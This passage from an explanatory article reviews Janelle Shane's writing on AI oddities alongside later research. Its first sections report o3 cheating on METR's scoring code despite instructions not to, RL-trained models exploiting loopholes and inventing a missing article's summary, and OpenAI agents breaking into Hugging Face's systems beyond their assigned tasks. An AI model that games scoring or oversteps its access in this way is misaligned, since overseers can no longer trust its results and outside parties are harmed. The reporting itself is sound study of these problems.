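This closely resembles the broken programs that got full marks once their answer files had disappeared, except that those programs had no information about what the experimenters wanted, while o3 could describe it. When METR showed o3 its own plan for the graphics task and asked whether it followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. In another task, METR added an instruction not to cheat, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of its 20 runs.

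One reason for caution is that a model's ability to judge a plan afterwards doesn't show that it used that judgment when making the plan. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions did match the user's intention. It may also have treated the tests as a game in which unconventional solutions were allowed. But METR could check some of o3's written reasoning with OpenAI's help, and the flagged examples did contain reasoning about how to cheat.

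These results are a problem for Shane's third principle, that AI doesn't really understand what people want it to do. They also complicate the fourth, that AI will do "exactly what you tell it to", because o3 cheated after METR told it not to. According to METR, o3 had learned in training that cheating led to high scores, and it kept cheating in tests that offered no reward. The fourth principle still works if "what you tell it" means whatever the training rewarded, but most chatbot users will take it to mean the instruction they typed.

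In 2025, METR considered the cheating it had seen fairly harmless because it was easy to spot. A more serious case followed in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test of their hacking abilities. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and that they had joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

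### Would a smarter AI be safer?

If AI's problem is that it isn't smart enough, making it smarter should help. AI safety researchers reply that greater ability makes a wrong objective more dangerous because, as Krakovna and colleagues said, it helps a system find loopholes.

Suppose, for example, that one possible solution in a thousand exploits a loophole and scores higher than any legitimate solution. A program that tries ten solutions at random has a 1% chance of finding such a loophole. With 1,000 tries the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. The objective is equally bad in all three cases, but the weakest program usually does no harm because it doesn't find the loophole.

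*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives some experimental support for this. It tested models in eight situations where an unintended action would score well. In one, the model had a list of tasks to complete, including summarising an article, but the article's file was empty. The scoring program only checked that every task had an answer in the right format. Some models made up a summary of the missing article.

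The researchers also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the developer had trained the first model further to make the second, using reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. The second model exploited loopholes more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Greater ability probably explains part of the increase, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to cheat. But the training may also have taught the later models to aim for a high score, and the experiment can't fully separate these explanations.

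Developers' choices probably matter as well as ability, since Grok 4 exploited loopholes most often and two Claude models did so least. Explicit instructions not to exploit a loophole helped substantially in this study, unlike in METR's test, but didn't eliminate the problem. A model that understands what people want should in principle be easier to train to do it. But METR worries that because developers can only penalise the cheating they detect, they may teach models to cheat in ways that are harder to notice. It cites work by OpenAI in which this sometimes happened.

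Shane's emphasis on present harms has a good defence that doesn't depend on the worm comparison. When she wrote the book, programs were already helping to decide who got a loan or parole, and people affected by a biased decision could object to it without any forecast about superintelligence. The bias is also hard to remove. Shane told Gizmodo that companies sometimes defend a program by saying they never gave it any information about race, but the program can often infer race from an applicant's postcode and college. Ordinary people can also act on such harms, for instance by deciding whether their community allows facial recognition.

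Some of these harms have grown as the systems improved. Garbled text from Shane's laptop in 2016 would not have fooled readers, but in *Please Don't Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, a later Scientific American interview, she pointed out that people trust newer chatbots because their text is so coherent. She mentioned AI-generated mushroom-hunting guides that contain dangerous advice, and said she hadn't predicted that people would sell such books.

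So there were good reasons to write about loans and parole in 2019, and there still are, but they don't support the claim that the danger lies there instead of in AI becoming too capable. The Hugging Face break-in makes the two hard to separate, since it was a present harm and the agents needed considerable skill to cause it.

### Reviews, teaching and public influence

Reviewers liked the book. Physics World called it "a deft, informative and often screamingly funny primer", and recommended it to physicists starting to use machine learning. A reviewer in *The Christian Science Monitor* found comfort in Shane's arguments that AI wouldn't take people's jobs. In shkspr.mobi's *Book Review* (January 2024), a blogger wanted more screenshots and hoped for an updated version, but thought the fundamentals "remain sound". The review came out before o3 and the other models in METR's study.

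Teachers have used both the book and the talk. Swarthmore College's computer science site hosts the book's first chapter among its course files. We Count's *The Danger of AI Is Weirder Than You Think*, part of a project on AI and inclusion at the Inclusive Design Research Centre, lists the talk as a beginner's resource. Net Literacy's *Best of TedX* also recommends the talk.

The book and talk's influence on research and policy is harder to find. The clearest example of researchers using Shane's work is still the sheep picture from her blog that appears in the paper on shortcut learning. *Janelle Shane*, a profile published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests some interest among people who deal with regulation, but it isn't evidence that the book or talk affected any rules.

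Nobody seems to have measured whether the book or the talk improved public understanding of AI. View counts and reading lists are evidence that people came across Shane's explanations, but they don't measure what people learned. Researchers would have to question people before and after, compare them with a group that had watched or read something else, and ask which parts people remembered. That matters because people who mainly remember the earthworm now have a poor idea of what AI can do, but remembering the falling tower should make it easier to understand what o3 did to METR's scoring code.

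## Experiments with large text and image models, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, the year her book came out, Shane started using networks that other people had trained on large amounts of internet text. Before that, she usually collected a list, trained a small network on it and published the best results. The larger models required a different method and made different mistakes.

Shane has generated Halloween costumes with each kind of model, so they are a convenient way to compare the models. In 2017 she couldn't find a big enough list of costumes, so she asked readers of AI Weirdness for suggestions, got about 4,500, and trained char-rnn on them. The network had to learn English spelling from the list alone, and the list contained no information about why "Statue of Liberty" is a plausible costume and "Statue of Pizza" isn't.

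In 2019 she used the costume list to fine-tune GPT-2, a larger network that OpenAI had trained on internet text. On AI Weirdness (2020), she counted "gothy giraffe" and "space squirrel" among the plausible results, and "Batman on egg" and "pajamas made of wood and spiders" among the others.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on a smaller dataset. A language model calculates

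$$p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

which is the probability of the next piece of text, $x_t$, given all the text before it. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Fine-tuning on costumes changes $\theta$, so that the model becomes more likely to write costumes whatever comes before. It also keeps much of what the model learned earlier, such as how to spell "giraffe".

Shane got access to GPT-3 in 2020, but it was too large for her to fine-tune. Its 175 billion weights would take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and OpenAI offered it only as an online service. She had to leave the weights unchanged and vary the prompt, the text that the model continues. When she gave GPT-3 the opening of an article about popular costumes for 2020, it continued with dull ones like "Scary Scream Mask".

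To get anything stranger, she wrote an opening that couldn't have been in the training data, which ended in October 2019. She explained that a virus had ruled out Halloween parties, so people needed costumes visible from far away, and that a neural network had come up with the list that followed. GPT-3's suggestions included putting "an enormous elf hat on a seagull" and mounting telescope lenses on one's arms.

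The early costumes were odd because char-rnn had learned so little, whereas GPT-3 was imitating a neural network's odd ideas, as the prompt called for. In another 2020 post on AI Weirdness, Shane asked what it means when networks are weird "because we've asked them to be", and suggested that the creative work might now lie in nudging them away from ordinary writing.

### A horse with four eyes

In June 2020, Shane tried using GPT-3 to answer questions. Its nonsense answers were hard to interpret because they could result from the prompt as well as from gaps in the model's knowledge. Her prompt, which she published on AI Weirdness, was just "Q:", the question of how many legs a horse has, and "A:" for GPT-3 to continue from. In ten trials, GPT-3 gave one wrong answer, two ordinary correct ones and seven that were technically correct but peculiar, such as "Four. You don't count the horse's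 nose as a leg." When she asked about a horse's eyes, only one answer in ten was correct.

She wondered whether a high temperature was the cause, and lowered it until the model gave the same answer every time: "Four. Two in front, two in back." The repetitions count as only one result at so low a temperature, but they do rule out an unlucky draw.

Shane also asked GPT-3 how a laser works, a subject she knows well. Its answer was confident and used much of the right vocabulary, but was almost completely wrong. She explained that the model works with text and not with the world, so it does not distinguish between sounding correct and being correct. A sentence saying there are nine giraffes in a living room is nearly identical to one saying there are none. The false sentence may even be closer to the model's training text, because people seldom mention that their living rooms contain no giraffes.

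A month later Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer who was experimenting heavily with GPT-3, posted on Twitter a general objection to such tests: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 seemed to fail, Gwern had usually found a prompt and settings that eventually worked.

The objection applies quite well to the horse example. Shane's prompt didn't indicate whether she wanted a factual answer or a joke, and she wrote that GPT-3 sometimes seemed to respond as if she had asked for jokes. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker used OpenAI's suggested prompt, which begins with sample questions and sensible answers, and GPT-3 answered that a giraffe has two eyes. Lacker's question wasn't about horses, but if GPT-3 had information about giraffes' eyes, it very probably had information about horses' eyes too.

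Better prompts had problems too. The computer scientist Ernest Davis tested one that told GPT-3 to answer "Yo be real" to nonsense, and he added the option of saying "I don't know". GPT-3 sometimes answered "Yo be real" to meaningful questions, and it answered "I don't know" to many easy ones. When Davis repeated some of the questions without the "I don't know" option, GPT-3 gave wrong answers to the ones it had previously answered that way. The option therefore probably hadn't stopped GPT-3 from answering those questions correctly.

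Nobody can try every prompt, so Gwern's principle, taken strictly, would make it impossible to show that a model lacks a particular piece of knowledge. A more practical test is how often a model is right when people phrase a question as they normally would. Shane's ten trials used only one phrasing, so they can't measure this, but they do show that GPT-3 could give a confident wrong answer to a plain question.

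### Small kiwis and missing platypuses

Shane's tests of image generators were often better controlled. For the post *How to disappear a platypus* (4 August 2022), she asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for animals whose size people tend to get wrong. Kiwi birds are about as big as chickens, but DALL-E 2 drew them tiny, and drew them even smaller when she asked for a kiwi fruit beside them.

She then asked DALL-E 2 for a hedgehog and a porcupine together, to see whether it would draw them at different sizes. A hedgehog fits in one hand, while a porcupine takes two arms to carry. It drew only hedgehogs, apart from one dog, and naming the porcupine first made no difference. It drew a recognisable porcupine when she asked for one alone, so the problem was asking for both animals together.

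When asked for a beaver and a platypus, DALL-E 2 drew more or less just beavers. This is weaker evidence about pairing, because the model couldn't draw a platypus alone properly either and sometimes left off the bill.

Shane concluded that these programs make unusual things resemble the norm. That fits the small kiwis and the missing bills, since most birds in photographs are smaller than a chicken and most mammals have no bill. It fits the porcupine less well, and the okapi, her own bonus example, is unusual but didn't disappear. DALL-E 2's design may explain the porcupine better. The program condenses a description into one list of numbers and generates the whole picture from it. The list for a hedgehog with a porcupine may be very close to the list for two hedgehogs.

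She also asked it for well-known brands, with prompts such as "A box of lucky charms cereal on a grocery store shelf". The pictures on AI Weirdness include a cereal box with actual honeycomb on it, a bowl of nothing but raisins, labelled "Rasn", and some colourful rocks called "Frfflys Stofls". DALL-E 2 had learned what packaging looks like, including its big letters, but not how to spell.

Another of Shane's experiments suggests why lettering came out so badly. In *The Kitten Effect*, she found that DALL-E 2 could draw one good kitten but not ten. To test whether the number of kittens was the cause, she asked for a single kitten that took up less of the picture, and it also came out much worse. The wood grain around it stayed sharp, so small objects seemed to lose detail for some reason other than a lack of pixels. Letters on a box are also small, and a slightly misshapen "i" can spoil a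 word, while a kitten's ear can be slightly misshapen and still look like an ear.

OpenAI's next generator, DALL-E 3, made cleaner pictures but still couldn't label them correctly. Its guide to basic shapes, posted on AI Weirdness, includes the labels "tringle", "hectanbie" and "sqale".

### Chatbots that grade their own drawings

By 2023 Shane was mostly using chatbots. For one post, she asked ChatGPT to draw animals in ASCII art, which is made of typed characters, and to rate the results. ChatGPT gave its running unicorn nine out of ten and praised its flowing lines, though Shane thought it looked like an elongated chickpea. Microsoft's Bing chat gave its own unicorn seven, and Google's Bard gave ten to its own drawing, which might have been a caterpillar crossed with a crab.

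Shane reported on AI Weirdness that she never saw ChatGPT rate one of its drawings below 7. Asking for a change raised the rating every time but once, when a drawing already rated 10 dropped to 9.5. When she asked for a long jumper's fingers to be clearer, ChatGPT added one diagonal line and raised its rating from 9 to 9.5.

People can disagree about whether a drawing looks like a unicorn, so Shane moved on to words. She asked ChatGPT to draw "lies" in large letters, and it drew something that clearly read "SIP". ChatGPT described the drawing as fairly accurate and, when she asked whether it said "SIP", answered that it didn't.

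In a follow-up on AI Weirdness, Shane described testing whether ChatGPT was misreading the letters in some consistent way. She pasted the same drawing into a new chat and asked what it said. This time ChatGPT answered "HELLO". Bard answered "Google".

ChatGPT's first answer came from the earlier text in the chat rather than from the drawing. That text had already identified the drawing as the word "lies", so the likeliest continuation was to repeat it. The new chat contained no such text, so the likeliest answer was a word that people often draw in ASCII art. ASCII art is also especially hard for a language model because the model receives it as one long string of characters, while the shapes depend on which characters line up vertically.

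This is an example of confabulation, a fluent and confident statement that is false or has no source. The word comes from medicine, where it describes patients who fill gaps in their memory with invented events and don't intend to deceive anyone. A model trained to predict text learns what an answer to a given question usually looks like. If it has the facts, they make the right answer likely. If it doesn't, some other answer is still the likeliest one, and it comes out in the same confident style, because confident answers are common in the training text. (Many people call this hallucination.)

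Shane met a more ordinary case when she tried Bing chat as a search engine. It listed things that had never existed, including, according to AI Weirdness, a post on her blog about *Battlestar Galactica*. Later in 2023 she used made-up answers like these to get strange ideas for drawings. Chatbots kept suggesting spooky graveyards, so she asked GPT-4 to list the drawing prompts she had published in earlier years, as she recounts in AI Weirdness' *Botober 2023* (2023). It made up new ones, which were her best results that year.

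Recent models still confabulate. In 2026 tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, models invented summaries of a missing article. Those models could score well by inventing something, though, so the cause may differ from that of ChatGPT's "lies".

### Hidden dolphins

In April 2024 a reader suggested that Shane ask ChatGPT for a Magic Eye picture. These pictures repeat a pattern across the page with small changes in spacing. Someone who focuses behind the page matches each repeat with its neighbour and sees the changes in spacing as depth. ChatGPT returned a psychedelic picture of a dolphin in plain view, with instructions to relax her vision to discover the hidden dolphin.

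The post *Hidden 3D Pictures* explains how this happened. ChatGPT wrote a description and passed it to DALL-E 3, which made the picture. ChatGPT didn't run image recognition on the picture, so it wrote its caption as if the picture matched the description. Shane compared such systems to a phone, where one app can open another without being the same program.

Google's Gemini, the renamed Bard, had a program for describing images. But when Shane asked it to describe the dove it had just made, it replied that this would give away the solution to the puzzle. When she uploaded one of the doves to a new chat, Gemini described an ordinary dove. She theorized that Gemini used image recognition only on pictures users had uploaded.

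Shane took the pictures as a reminder that these models don't understand a request or the basic steps for fulfilling it. The dolphin is poor evidence that they don't understand the request. When given a similar request for a unicorn, ChatGPT correctly specified in its description for DALL-E 3 that the animal should appear only when someone viewed the picture in the right way. But ChatGPT couldn't see the resulting picture, and it didn't mention this. Her other test is better evidence because it used only text. ChatGPT drew the word "BLUFF" as something like "BLLk" and still read it back as "BLUFF".

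This blind spot depended on having two separate programs. A March 2025 update to *AI is WEIRD* (2023), a blog post partly inspired by Shane's work, quotes the claim that ChatGPT's new image generator was "natively multimodal", meaning that one model handles both text and pictures. Access to the picture doesn't guarantee a correct caption, though. The image-description model in *YARD* (2026) was given a picture of sheep and added people to its description.

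### AI-text detectors

ChatGPT's popularity with students created a market for programs that claim to recognise its writing. In *Don't use AI detectors for anything important*, Shane (2023) cited a Stanford University study of seven such programs. The detectors wrongly labelled 48% to 76% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written, compared with 0% to 12% for native speakers. The average for the non-native speakers' essays, which came from the TOEFL language test, was 61.3%, according to Tech & Learning's *AI Detectors Discriminate Against Non-Native Speakers, Says Stanford Research*. Nearly all of these essays were flagged by at least one detector, and about a fifth were flagged by all seven.

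Shane tested AI detectors on a passage from her own book about a magic hole in the ground that produces random sandwiches. One detector rated it very likely to be AI-written. Another, which had supposedly made no mistakes with native speakers in the study, gave it a moderate likelihood. She then used a trick from the study and had ChatGPT rewrite the passage in "literary language". A sandwich's old socks became "forsaken hosiery", and the second detector rated the new text as likely to be entirely human. Versions in Old English and in the style of Dr Seuss also passed as human.

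These results make sense if a detector measures how predictable the words are. Language models tend to choose likely words, but so do people writing in a language they are still learning and authors explaining something simply. "Forsaken hosiery" is much harder to predict. The second detector rated Shane's sentence about jam, ice cubes and old socks as the most human in her original passage, probably because it was also hard to predict.

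Shane concluded that a student who used AI and knew about detectors was less likely to get caught than an honest student was to get accused. She told Pastis (2023), in the Fortune article *Don't use AI detectors for anything important*, that many people had replied on Tumblr that detectors had flagged papers they wrote themselves. People whose papers had been flagged had more reason to reply than others, so the replies aren't evidence of how common this was.

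Critics still make her argument. *Proving Humanity*, published by Authors Alliance in July 2026, repeats the finding about non-native speakers and adds that for every detector there is a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to get past it. But its examples of false accusations date from 2023, including one in which a detector attributed the US Constitution to AI.

Some detectors have improved a great deal since then. In 2025 a commercial detector called Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text, or the reverse, in a test based on 1,992 passages. It also stayed accurate on very short texts and on text altered by humanizers, so Shane's claim that detectors are easy to fool no longer applies to the best of them. But the passages came from news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of review, so the test doesn't show how Pangram would treat a language learner's essay. In schools,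 even a false positive rate of 0.5% would mean 50 false accusations for every 10,000 honest essays.

### Back to the laptop

Shane told Scientific American that an AI-generated pickup line would now probably be "a depressing remix of Internet pickup lines", because models have memorised so many. She missed the half-garbled text from her laptop and thought it almost a shame that newer programs wrote so coherently. But she still valued their mistakes. In 2023 a giraffe was born without spots at a zoo in Tennessee, and programs that label images described its coat as spotted. The internet had hardly any pictures of giraffes without spots, so the programs couldn't rely on what giraffes usually look like to describe this one correctly.

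In the same interview, she advised against using generative AI for anything where a correct answer matters, because its training rewards sounding correct. This advice is too broad now that OpenAI's models have proved the local smoothing conjecture. But a computer checked that proof, and Shane did accept uses of AI where the output is checked, praising drug researchers who use it to suggest compounds and then test them in a laboratory.

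For her own amusement, she has gone back to char-rnn. In 2025 she trained it on the Halloween costumes again and got "Burderous bread cat". She also gave it the start of "Kpop Demon Hunters", a film too recent for her old list, and it produced "Kpop Dog" and "Kpop Donald science". Readers sent more costumes, bringing the list to 8,362, but most of those from the film were names of single characters. The one entry with the title spelled it "K-Pop", and AI Weirdness (2025) explains that char-rnn has no way to connect a capital P with a small one. The network also produced many Ginsburgs, because one person had submitted more than 60 puns on the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg's name.

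Shane has also returned to an older model for Botober, her set of drawing prompts for each day of October. She started it in 2019 and at first used each year's newest text models. Her favourite set is from 2022, when the GPT models were "small enough to be absolutely bonkers". For 2026 she tried Gemma 3, an open model from Google, but gave up when it suggested "The Autumnal Autumning" twice in one list. She then trained char-rnn on 42,000 racehorse names from the Jockey Club, which registers thoroughbreds. *Giddy up, it's Botober 2026* (Shane, 2026), published on 30 September, lists the 31 prompts, including "Lady Attackpot", "Swinging Bedchin" and "Excessive Wet".

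Most of the blog's other recent posts are about lasers. In September 2026 Shane wrote about the lasers in *Clash of the Titans* and ranked the gems in the cartoon *Steven Universe* as laser materials. *Laser Light Cannon* (Shane, 2026), posted on 6 November, reviews a weapon from the same cartoon. Shane objects that its owners store it without a lens cap, drag it behind a van and set it up on a sandy beach. She finds it more realistic that nobody can get it to start. Some real lasers produce short pulses only after someone has repeatedly jolted a mirror, and the scientists who do this can come to believe that a certain hand or catchphrase helps. The cartoon's heroes think their cannon fired because Steven was touching it and said the right words, but Shane thinks it fired by chance.
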